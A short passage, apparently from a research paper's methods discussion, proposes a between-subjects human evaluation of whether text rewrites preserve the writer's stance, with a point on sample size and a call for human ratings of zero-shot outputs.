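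Studies need to check separately whether rewrites preserve the writer's stance, and Röttger and colleagues' design would suit this well. One group of readers sees only the original posts, another sees only the rewrites, and both estimate what the writer believes. Because no reader sees both versions, the number of words they share can't influence the estimates. The sample also has to be large enough, because even if none of 100 rewrites reverses the stance, the true reversal rate could still be about 3%.

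Finally, people should rate the zero-shot outputs themselves, which neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Pesaranghader and colleagues had them do.
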